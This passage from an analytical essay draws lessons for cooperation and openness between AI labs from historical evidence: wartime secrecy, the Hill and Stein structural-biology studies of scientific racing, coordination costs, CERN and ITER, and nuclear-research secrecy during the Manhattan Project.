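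Gross concludes that the orders did seem to keep sensitive technology out of public view. This matters for the argument about dangerous knowledge, because secrecy would be easy to reject if it slowed research without protecting anything. Here it reduced follow-on research but apparently achieved the government's aim. However, the orders applied to selected inventions during a war, and the government could enforce them by law. A lab has no such power over an employee who leaves knowing its secret method.

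When the First World War began in 1914, scientists in the Allied countries lost much of their contact with scientists in the Central countries (Germany, Austria-Hungary and their partners), and a boycott of the Central scientists continued the separation after the war. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that scientists cited recent work from abroad less and that the titles of papers from different countries became less alike.

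Scientists who cite the newest research were long known to write more influential papers. But as the three authors explain in an article for the economics site VoxEU, this could simply mean that the most productive scientists cite each other. The war cut scientists off from foreign research for reasons unrelated to their talent, so the three compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. Both groups lived through the war, but the first lost access to far more of the work it had been building on.

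After 1914, the scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific words, including words that later appeared in patents, which suggests that technology suffered as well as basic science. Iaria and colleagues found that the decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The most prolific scientists had the largest absolute decline in output.

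If AI research works the same way, the effect of secrecy depends more on which papers a lab withholds than on how many. Google DeepMind reportedly delays strategically sensitive papers, so holding back even a few could do disproportionate harm. But AI labs are much less isolated than the scientists of 1914, because their researchers change jobs and outsiders can use many of their products. The war also stopped visits, letters and conferences, not just the exchange of journals, so the study can't show how much of the loss came from not reading foreign papers.

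### Competition and care

Unlike these studies, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tests whether competition makes researchers less careful. It examines structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Structural biologists typically grow a crystal of a protein, expose it to X-rays, and fit a model of the molecule to the resulting pattern. They then deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971.

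The field suits the question because the archive scores every structure on how detailed the data are, how well the model fits them, and how many physically unlikely angles it contains. These scores measure how well the scientist did the work, regardless of interest in the protein. Hill and Stein combined them into one index of quality. They also predicted how many citations each project would attract, which they call its potential, using only what a researcher would have known at the start, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

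Their main sample contains the first known structures of 20,434 proteins. Among the structures from ordinary laboratories, they compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential importance with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were about 60% more likely to involve two teams racing to publish. Researchers finished these projects about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

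Important proteins might also just be harder to work on. Hill and Stein use several comparisons to separate competition from the importance and difficulty of the problem:

- **Size of the molecule.** Larger molecules are harder to model, and size strongly predicts quality. Adjusting for it reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about 10%.
- **The same researcher.** Careless people might be drawn to famous problems. But individual researchers also did worse work on their own high-potential projects than on their other ones.
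- **Scientists with less reason to race.** Publicly funded structural-genomics groups exist to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. If difficulty explained everything, quality would fall just as steeply with potential in these groups. It fell much less steeply. The difference implies that competition lowers the quality of high-potential structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by more than four months.
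- **A survey with random assignment.** Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those who read that a rival was very unlikely expected to spend 17 months finishing it, and those who read that a rival was very likely expected to spend 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer quality checks, with a drop of 3.4% on the survey's index.

The comparison with the structural-genomics groups is the most convincing because it uses real work and removes any difficulty that affects both kinds of scientist. It suggests that more than a third of the original 0.7 gap may have causes other than competition. However, these groups might race a little too, in which case the remaining 0.4 understates the effect of competition. The effect on quality in the survey is small, but people may not like to admit that they would skip checks. A larger version with 8,237 researchers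 found similar responses in most of the other fields it covered.

Scientists rush even though second place is worth quite a lot. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), found that teams that lose a race get about 21% fewer citations than they otherwise would. In the race models, winning brings a large private reward, but these results suggest that a fairly modest reward is enough to make people hurry. A lab that expects to lose most of a market by coming second has a stronger reason to cut corners than a biologist does.

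Later researchers recovered about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. This usually meant starting over with a new crystal, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The range is wide because it is uncertain how much a structure costs and which repeats were attempts to fix a rushed one. The middle of the range is comparable to the $3 billion cost of the Human Genome Project.

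Sharing finished results in a public archive doesn't stop structural biologists from racing to finish them. They are secretive while they work, and whoever publishes first gets most of the credit. The structural-genomics groups cared less about credit and released their structures over a year sooner on average, partly because they didn't wait to write a paper. An AI research commons might likewise get both care and speed, but only if its staff didn't depend on being first.

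Structural biology once had an informal rule that limited racing. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that protein alone. The rule broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce. The rule required teams to disclose what they were working on but not how, which is close to what Fudenberg and Koh recommend for AI firms. Hill and Stein note that some journals now promise to treat papers that narrowly lost a race like papers that won, which reduces the advantage of coming first. In a policy brief, they also suggest that subsidised collaborative research could weaken the incentive to cut corners. They do not call for less competition overall, because competition also makes people work harder.

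### Who pays for the next discovery

Most of these events released knowledge that already existed. Williams (2017), in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, separates the effect of patents on later research from their effect on the original investment. The mouse, gene and Bell studies mainly measure effects on later research. Schumpeter and Arrow's argument is about the original investment, on which there is less evidence.

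The mouse study is somewhat reassuring because Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice after the agreements. But academics can earn grants and credit for creating a mouse even if nobody pays for a licence, so their response may be weak evidence of how a company with investors to repay would act.

Firms that received many wartime secrecy orders moved their patenting into other areas of technology, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Gross reports that some firms, especially those outside the wartime research effort, temporarily stopped patenting altogether. Secrecy caused these changes, but critics of openness describe the same mechanism, in which a firm that can't patent or sell an invention has less to gain from making another. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, though, and some of these firms may have kept inventing without applying for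 them.

The Bell settlement hardly tests how openness affects decisions to fund research. It freed patents on work that Bell had already paid for, so it couldn't change the decision to do that work. A rule requiring AI labs to publish all their future discoveries could affect what they fund, because they would know about the rule before deciding. Even a one-time release could affect future investment if labs came to expect another.

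The genome race shows how the two effects can oppose each other. Celera's restrictions covered 6% of genes for up to two years. If its challenge made the public project finish in 2003 instead of 2005, the whole genome arrived two years earlier. On those assumptions, competition from a closed rival saved science more time than the restrictions lost. Williams doesn't judge Celera's entry overall, but she argues that a lump-sum payment might have worked better than its restrictions. A government could have paid Celera to release its gene data immediately, rewarding the company without delaying anyone else. The same approach could work for an AI safety technique that a lab was reluctant to give away, if the buyer could judge its value.

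### When more follow-on research is a danger

It is reasonable to count an extra paper or diagnostic test in genetics as a gain, but people disagree about whether extra AI capability research is one. The new researchers who started working with DuPont's mice and the young companies that built on Bell's patents are the kind of newcomers Bostrom expects openness to attract. These cases are good evidence that openness speeds up discovery, and also some evidence for his worry that it brings more contenders into a race. New entrants and more varied approaches are much easier to welcome in safety research.

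None of the studies measures the risk of a catastrophe. The closest substitute is the quality of protein structures, which understates what could go wrong with AI. A scientist can solve a bad structure again for roughly $120,000, but some failures of an advanced AI system might be irreversible. Structural biologists rushed in a field where a public archive scores everyone's work. AI has no agreed score for safety, so a lab that cut corners on it would be harder to catch.

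## What it costs to coordinate many teams

The effort of coordinating teams is mainly an objection to collaboration and pooling, and only a weak one to publishing. In joint work, that effort depends largely on how many people have to deal with each other.

### How links multiply

In a group of *n* people, each person can talk to *n* − 1 others. Each link joins two people, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, a number that grows much faster than the group.

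| Arrangement | Possible links |
|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 |
| 50 people | 1,225 |
| 500 people, all free to talk to each other | 124,750 |
| 500 people in 50 units of ten, linked only through unit leaders | 3,475 |

The last row shows why large organisations have departments. Each unit of ten has 45 internal links, which makes 2,250 for all 50 units, and the 50 leaders have 1,225 links among themselves. Dividing the group removes 97% of the possible links. But an engineer who needs something another unit knows has to go through two leaders, and either of them may fail to see why it matters, so division works well only when the units rarely need each other.

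The same arithmetic applies to labs. Five separate labs of 500 people have about 620,000 possible links in total. If they merged, they would have 3.1 million. If each lab instead stayed separate and appointed one liaison, the five liaisons would add only ten links. They might be enough to pass on warnings about a newly discovered flaw, but they couldn't design a model on behalf of 2,500 colleagues.

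### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. When the project fell behind, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he generalised this into what programmers now call *Brooks's law*: adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need time to learn the project, the people who teach them stop doing their own work, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Some tasks also can't be split.

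Suppose ten programmers have ten weeks of work left, or 100 person-weeks, and five more join. The new programmers need six weeks of training, during which each takes up half of one experienced programmer's time. In those six weeks the team completes 45 person-weeks of work instead of 60. Fifteen people then finish the remaining 55 in 3.7 weeks, so the whole job takes 9.7 weeks, only slightly less than the original ten. If the team of fifteen also loses a tenth of its time to extra communication, the job takes 10.1 weeks, longer than if no one had joined.

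If 50 weeks of work were left instead of ten, the same recruits would bring the finish forward by about ten weeks. Brooks called his own law an "outrageous oversimplification", and it applies mainly to people who arrive near the end. OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to artificial general intelligence and start assisting it, but adding hundreds of people at that stage might slow the rival down. OpenAI could help more by lending computing power or testing the rival's model, because neither requires the two staffs to merge.

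### Agreeing on things

Besides talking to each other, partners have to agree on aims. A lab that wants a product may need a different model from a university that wants to understand models. They need shared standards, because they can't compare results from safety tests that define failure differently. They also have to divide the credit. Particle physicists do this by listing everyone, and one 2015 paper on the Higgs boson named more than 5,000 authors. That is fair, but a future employer can learn almost nothing from the list about who did what. Partners also need vetting and access rules, since each new partner is another place where secrets can leak. A decision that one manager could make in an afternoon may have to wait for several boards or governments.

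Distance makes most of the work of coordinating teams harder. In *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams*, Cummings (2010) says that teams working at a distance talk informally less, have less common ground, and face more delays and misunderstandings. Mors et al. add that incentives are hard to align across organisations, which is probably the largest problem for rival labs.

### Projects spread over several universities

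The best-known field evidence comes from projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Cummings and Kiesler first studied 62 collaborations from 1998 and 1999. According to the abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, projects involving more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, but projects whose leaders came from more universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing researchers together in person reduced these problems only slightly.

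These results count against joint work between AI labs, which would still cross the institutional boundaries that caused the coordination problems. The labs would gain little from the finding that mixing disciplines is harmless, because their researchers mostly share a discipline.

A larger study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), covered 491 projects. Projects with more universities again produced fewer outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students, and they also coordinated less. This weaker coordination statistically accounted for the worse outcomes. The two practices that best predicted success were clearly dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between the investigators.

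So the loss doesn't seem inevitable, but the study can't show that a badly run project would recover by adopting these practices, because teams that already get on well may find it easier to divide work and share knowledge. The participants also judged their own success, and they were academics sharing a grant, not companies competing for customers.

### Do large teams produce less original work?

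Coordination might also affect what kind of research a team does. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) examined more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The version published in *Nature* in 2019 used 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019). The team-size study counts a paper as having displaced its predecessors, or *disrupted* the field, if later researchers cite it without citing the work it built on. If they cite both, the paper has *developed* existing ideas.

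The disruption index measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, minus the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, divided by the number that cite the paper or any of its references. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite it along with a reference, and twelve cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2.

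Wu and colleagues found that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper among the most cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one among the most disruptive 5%. Some of this reflects the different problems that large teams take on. When the researchers compared the same scientist's work in teams of different sizes, and adjusted for subject, nearly two thirds of the effect remained.

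Critics object to the index itself. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, point out that larger teams cite more references, and a longer list gives later papers more chances to cite one of them. In the example above, a longer list might change the counts to five, three and 32. The index would then drop from 0.2 to 0.05 even if the paper's contribution were the same. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references so that teams of every size had lists of similar length, the result reversed and larger teams came out as more disruptive.

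They then built a new index, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. Across 47 million papers, the average score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also ranks prize-winning and other celebrated papers above ordinary ones at least 94% of the time, while the old index does so between 26% and 79% of the time, depending on the prize or list.

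Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, they show that the new index classes almost every major discovery as disruptive. For example, a Nobel-winning experiment that extended an earlier discovery about ultracold atoms from rubidium to sodium scores −0.55 on the old index, as a developing paper should, but +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel papers that the old index classes as developing, the new index gives 106 a positive score. This happens because most references are obscure, so a famous paper easily draws more attention than they do, and in an average they outweigh the one or two predecessors that mattered. An index can therefore be good at identifying important papers without being able to distinguish disruptive papers from developing ones.

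The reply supports only half of the original claim, though. Among papers with equally long reference lists, teams are still more likely than solo authors to produce strongly developing work. The reply doesn't report the same comparison for strongly disruptive work, which is the half that people quote when they argue for small teams. Large teams probably do often extend existing ideas, but it is much less certain that they rarely have new ones.

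This evidence also applies poorly to AI. Wu and colleagues found the pattern in about 90% of disciplines, but computing was among the exceptions, possibly because their data cover journals and computer scientists mostly publish at conferences. Frontier labs publish little of their important work in either venue.

### Thinking together at a distance

The evidence on remote collaboration is also disputed. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) used 20 million papers and 4 million patents to compare teams in one city with teams spread over several. The share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from 28% for teams in one place to 22% for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. But after they adjusted for field, period, team size, the individual authors and other factors, the share fell only from 20.4% to 19.5%. Most of the raw gap therefore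 came from other differences between the teams, and the remaining gap depends on the disputed disruption index.

Their evidence on who does what is more useful, because it comes from authors' own statements in about 90,000 papers. Scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when working with people nearby, and the same scientists did so in 51% when working remotely. The share who performed experiments barely changed. In remote teams, junior and senior researchers were especially unlikely to think up a project together.

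Teams that are far apart seem to work together better on tasks they can specify in advance. Labs on different continents could run agreed safety tests on each other's models quite easily, but they would find it harder to invent a new kind of test together. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so distance is a smaller obstacle for them than rivalry.

### CERN

Teams can become very large and still succeed. Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Under its treaty, member states pay into a common budget roughly in proportion to national income. This budget funds the whole laboratory, so CERN doesn't have to negotiate a new coalition for each machine.

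CERN's largest machine is the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring that smashes protons together. No single university could afford one, and sharing one is cheaper than building several. CERN put it in a tunnel it had dug for an earlier collider and feeds it with protons from older accelerators. CERN controlled the design of the 1,232 main bending magnets, bought the superconducting cable for them and supplied it to three companies that assembled the magnets.

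The physicists who use the collider work in separate teams. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments, each have thousands of members and their own detector. Both look for the same particles so that each can check the other's results. They use different magnets and sensors and analyse their data separately, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. In July 2012 both announced a new particle of about the same mass, the Higgs boson, and physicists accepted it quickly because two rival groups had agreed.

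Two teams can still make the same mistake. In late 2015 both saw hints of another, heavier particle, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. The hints vanished when more data arrived in 2016. A second team protects against faulty equipment and wishful analysis, but less well against chance patterns in the data.

CERN had planned to start the Large Hadron Collider in 2005 but didn't circulate protons in it until September 2008, and the project ran hundreds of millions of Swiss francs over budget. Nine days after the first protons circulated, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets damaged the machine and shut it down for over a year.

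### ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, should produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power it takes in. Its members are the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and India. Europe is responsible for about 45% of the construction costs and the others for about 9% each, but the members contribute mostly components and buildings and little money, as Nuclear Engineering International explains.

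Each member has an agency that orders its share of the parts from its own industry. *Final Accounts 2025* (2026), from the European agency, Fusion for Energy, explains that each package of work has an agreed value in credits, which the member earns as it reaches milestones, whatever it spends. This gives each member a reason to control its costs, but it also means that a change to the central design can leave an agency with a bill it never agreed to. Fusion for Energy calls such changes "a major problem", and since 2015 a central reserve fund has paid for them.

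The reactor's exhaust system, which consists of 54 large cassettes, shows how finely the members split the work. In *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (2025), ITER's director-general, Barabaschi, explains that Japan makes the outer targets, Europe the inner targets and the cassette bodies, and Russia the domes. The parts all go to China for assembly and then to France. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) reports that Russia has kept its role despite European sanctions. A project that depends on parts from every member would struggle to go on without one of them.

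Members accept this arrangement because they want their own companies to learn how to build fusion reactors, and in that respect it has worked. Before ITER, the world made about 15 tonnes a year of the superconducting strand that ITER's most powerful magnets need. Nine suppliers in six members raised this to 100 tonnes a year at the peak.

ITER's schedule has slipped badly. According to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, the partners spent 18 months deadlocked over where to build the reactor. They once expected the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2016, but by that year they had moved it to 2025. Under the current plan, from 2024, research starts in 2034, and operation with the full fusion fuel, deuterium and tritium, starts in 2039 instead of 2035. The four-year delay to full-fuel operation is a fairer measure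 than the nine-year delay to first operation. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* explains that the 2025 date was for a brief low-energy test, while the new plan begins with a much more complete machine.

The cost is harder to state, because nobody adds up what the seven members spend on their own parts. The 2001 design was expected to cost €5 billion in total, and by 2010 the estimate was about €15 billion. At the end of 2025, Fusion for Energy put Europe's share of construction alone at €23.3 billion. Inflation explains only some of the increase, since the same share is €16 billion in 2008 prices.

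Governments have also been slow to commit to the new plan. In June 2024, the ITER Council told the project to use it as a working plan, but the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings* (2025) notes that the council had not formally approved it.

ITER's problems also had causes other than split procurement. In a presentation for ITER, Alain Becoulet attributed the delays to late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, Covid and "unrealistic plans". Some sections of the reactor vessel arrived with edges too inaccurate to weld together, and cooling pipes on the thermal shields cracked. A single buyer could also have received bad parts, but it might have found it easier to hold one supplier responsible.

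The project has done much better recently. Engineers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main modules almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh in late November 2026, as Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports. The schedule was easier to beat because it was written after the worst delays. Still, the same seven members are supplying parts under the same treaty, so better management and a realistic plan can evidently overcome some of the difficulty of dividing the work.

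### Why CERN coordinated better

The most obvious difference is whether contributors give money or parts. An organisation with money can drop a bad supplier, move funds to whatever is late and change a design without asking who will pay. One that receives parts has to persuade an agency in another country to make such changes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because CERN's detectors also depend on parts from institutes around the world, and the United States and Japan, among others, contributed components to the collider.

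Experience probably mattered as much. When CERN approved the collider, it had been building accelerators for forty years and already had a budget and a permanent staff who knew each other. ITER's members had to create an organisation, agree on its rules and build an unprecedented machine at the same time. CERN also kept the accelerator, the most tightly connected work, under one management, while separate teams worked on detectors that didn't have to fit together. At ITER, different members are responsible for parts of the core machine that do have to fit together.

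ITER's task is also harder in some ways. It is a nuclear installation with a safety regulator that can stop work, and nobody had built a fusion reactor of that size before. Two cases aren't enough to separate all these causes, but they make it doubtful that "a CERN for AI", which several researchers and politicians have proposed, would work like CERN just because several governments paid for it.

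### What carries over to AI

AI labs would avoid many of ITER's problems. They can copy code between continents in seconds, and a test can reveal the same day that two pieces don't fit. They don't have to ship a 300-tonne magnet or wait years to find out that its edges are wrong. Programmers have also long divided software into parts with agreed connections, so that people can improve one part without consulting everyone else.

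Frontier training needs huge numbers of chips, and a few companies own most of them. A joint project would have to persuade those companies to lend chips or find billions to buy its own. It would also need to choose a site, because training one model across distant data centres is technically harder. Each government that paid for the project would have reason to want the data centre, jobs and contracts at home. The same motive led the members of the ITER fusion reactor project to divide the manufacture of its parts among themselves.

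Delays would also matter more in AI than in fusion. If a leading model stays competitive for only a few months, as the OECD's figures suggest, an 18-month argument over a site would outlast several generations of models. A joint project that moved at ITER's speed would probably not end the race between labs, since companies outside the project would be far ahead before it trained its first model. Governments could give the project more time by restricting those companies, but that would require a much larger agreement.

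The partners would also have more to lose by cooperating. ATLAS and CMS compete for discoveries, but neither can sell what it discovers. An AI lab's best training method may be worth billions, so the lab has a reason to send its second-best people to a joint project and withhold its best ideas. A clear division of responsibility, which helped the university projects, wouldn't remove this incentive.

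All this favours joint work on tasks that labs can separate from their products. Two labs could each test the same model for dangerous abilities, using different methods and not sharing results until both had finished, as the CERN experiments do. They would need access to the model and agreement on what to look for, but they wouldn't need to share training methods or merge their staffs. The testing would cost twice as much, which seems reasonable for a serious danger.

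The team studies cover work published before AI agents did much research, so their findings may not hold now. An agent can read a project's entire record in minutes, which reduces the training time behind Brooks's law, and a few people can now direct work that once needed a large staff. For example, Buckmaster and Alpöge's Navier–Stokes proof went further than the one OpenAI's 10,000 agents had found. That is only one success, and both were already experts, so it doesn't establish the best size for a team. But if small groups can increasingly do the work of large ones, labs have less reason to pool their staff to make faster progress. They would still need people to check the agents' output, which can be much more than a small group can read.

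## Secrecy and exchange in nuclear research

Before nuclear physicists in the 1930s and 1940s could coordinate their work, they often had to decide whether to tell each other anything at all, knowing that what they shared might help somebody build a weapon.

A historical case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens, because nobody can rerun 1940 under different secrecy rules. The famous cases are also a biased sample, since people remember the secrets that seem to have changed a war and forget the many that made no difference. People who fear dangerous knowledge usually cite the discovery of fission, but those who favour openness can cite the later history of fusion. Cases from nuclear research also share a field and several of the same people, so four of them are weaker evidence than four independent cases would be.

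### Szilard's plan and the French refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. His British colleagues thought his chain reaction was unworkable and found the idea of secrecy in science alien, as Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

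In January 1939 news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called fission. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms. Leo Szilard wanted to keep any findings about whether this happened private. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a danger he thought unlikely and Szilard by assuming it was real.

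On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was also studying whether fission releases neutrons. He said that a cable might follow, but none came for weeks. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard and didn't mention secrecy. In March the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing but had asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

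Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who came first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed to this. The French refused, for several reasons:

- They thought a bomb was many years away, because it seemed to need tons of natural uranium. Nuclear power looked closer.
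- They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind it.
- If somebody else published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power.
- Private copies would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
- An American news service had wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington had already announced their discovery, so the secret seemed to be out.

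Joliot also disliked secrecy on principle. The US government's official history, Smyth's 1945 *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives the much simpler explanation that Joliot apparently refused because one letter had appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart's account is better evidence because he used the French team's papers and recollections, though people explaining such a decision after Hiroshima have reason to make it sound carefully considered.

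The Americans gave up and published too. In April the French estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and both countries started official research programmes. A member of the French team, interviewed for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *World War II*, remembered the exchange with Fermi's group as "a kind of collaboration by publication". The exchange was fast and productive, but it also helped start the rival programmes that Szilard had feared.

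### Why the ban held in 1940

A similar plan succeeded a year later. Gregory Breit, a physicist on a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates. Smyth reports that this voluntary arrangement was very successful.

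Breit had an official position, which Szilard had lacked, and his plan protected the authors' credit. But the main difference was the war. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who led the physicists at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

A ban also depends on authors recognising which results are dangerous. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process because they hadn't connected their work with fission.

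Secrecy also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that prominent American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

### The graphite measurement

The most consequential secret may have been the measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon, in the form of very pure graphite, absorbed few enough to work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he gave in when George Pegram, a senior colleague, also asked.

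German physicists also measured carbon's neutron absorption and wrongly concluded that it was too high. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Other historians are more doubtful. Mark Walker has argued that the German error about graphite mattered less than the cost of purifying it. The physicist Wilhelm Hanle pointed out that impurities such as boron could explain the bad result, and German army officials knew that purer graphite would help. They judged it too expensive because they expected to get heavy water more cheaply from occupied Norway. Fermi's result might still have changed their minds by proving that graphite works, which they could only suspect. But a bomb would also have required enormous factories, which the German army never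 built. In 1942 it decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), the Allies feared a German bomb until 1944, although the Germans had made little progress towards one. Keeping Fermi's result secret therefore probably delayed a German reactor, but the case that it prevented a German bomb is much weaker.

The secrecy also misled America's friends. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 favoured heavy water, and the British followed their lead. Weisskopf's plan would have avoided this by sending the manuscript to cooperating laboratories.

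### Groves and the need to know

In 1942 the US Army took over the bomb project, and General Leslie Groves tightened its compartmentalisation. He argued that people who knew less could reveal less, and that the rule made them "stick to their knitting" instead of following their curiosity. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how officials divided up factory blueprints so that no one could work out what the factories were for, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. An agreement of June 1943 named the people at Chicago and Los Alamos who could talk to each other and barred them from discussing some subjects, including production reactors and the timetable.

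Groves's second reason has some support. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who ran the project's day-to-day work, recalled a contest at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, between Lawrence's scientists and young women operating machines that separated uranium. The women didn't know what the machines were for, but they produced more, because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small changes.

The physicist Richard Feynman had the opposite experience at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that the army had assigned technically gifted young recruits to run calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the project, they invented better methods and finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. The explanation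 doesn't account for all of the improvement, because Feynman had also just replaced a manager who had been neglecting the group, and the group had started running several problems at once. The two stories are compatible if ignorance does little harm to routine work and much more to work that people could improve by understanding it, such as most AI research.

In *Documents from Restricted Data*, Wellerstein describes the 1943 policy of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, as a middle ground between Groves's rule and the full exchange that most of the scientists wanted. Oppenheimer also held a regular colloquium where the scientific staff heard about problems from across the laboratory. Scientists could talk fairly freely inside Los Alamos without the outside world hearing, because the site was isolated and fenced, and censors read the mail.

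One of those scientists was Klaus Fuchs, who was passing information to the Soviet Union. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet project one or two years. Stricter compartmentalisation would have given Fuchs less to pass on, though it might also have slowed the American bomb. Nobody has measured how much time the colloquium saved.

### Szilard's eighteen months

After the war, Szilard told a congressional committee that without compartmentalisation the United States could have had the bomb "eighteen months earlier". He said the project had failed to put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment".

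Szilard (1944) wrote *Proposed Conversation with Bush* as notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, the head of American military research. According to the notes, officials restricted discussion between uranium groups from autumn 1940. Szilard and Fermi were measuring fission at Columbia, while Harold Urey was working at the same university on separating uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. Together they knew enough to see that separated uranium-235 could make a small bomb, but with discussion restricted, none of them saw it. The US government learned it from the British in the middle of 1941.

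Much of this is credible. In spring 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, had worked out that a small bomb was possible. When the British sent their reports to Washington, the chairman of the American uranium committee locked them in his safe without showing them to the committee's members. Scientists much closer to Groves than Szilard was also had doubts about compartmentalisation. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, asked for more people to be exempt from it, and Groves's own scientific adviser worried that the 1943 rules were too strict. James Franck, a physicist who had directed the Chicago laboratory's chemistry division, admitted after the war that the army had needed to be unrelenting about secrecy, but said it had come at a "stiff price" in talent and time.

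The eighteen-month figure is much weaker. By Szilard's own dates, the restrictions began in autumn 1940 and the British news arrived in mid-1941, so this mistake could have caused a delay of about nine months. He lists other delays, including six months before the project's scientists recognised how pure their plutonium had to be. But plutonium and uranium-235 were parallel routes to a bomb, so these delays can't simply be added together. The notes also list a lack of money before 1942 as a cause, and Smyth's figures support this. By November 1941 the government had approved about $300,000 for uranium research, compared with several million dollars for one radar laboratory. The British took more than a year to turn Frisch and Peierls's calculation into an official report, even though they could discuss it.

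Szilard was also a frustrated participant whose predictions were often too pessimistic. He gave the big reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and one of the uranium plants at best an even chance of working, but they all worked. The first Hanford reactor stalled in 1944, when a by-product of fission absorbed too many neutrons. It recovered because du Pont, the chemical company Szilard accused of spoiling the scientists' design, had cautiously added room for extra fuel. Compartmentalisation probably delayed the bomb by months, but nobody can reliably say how many.

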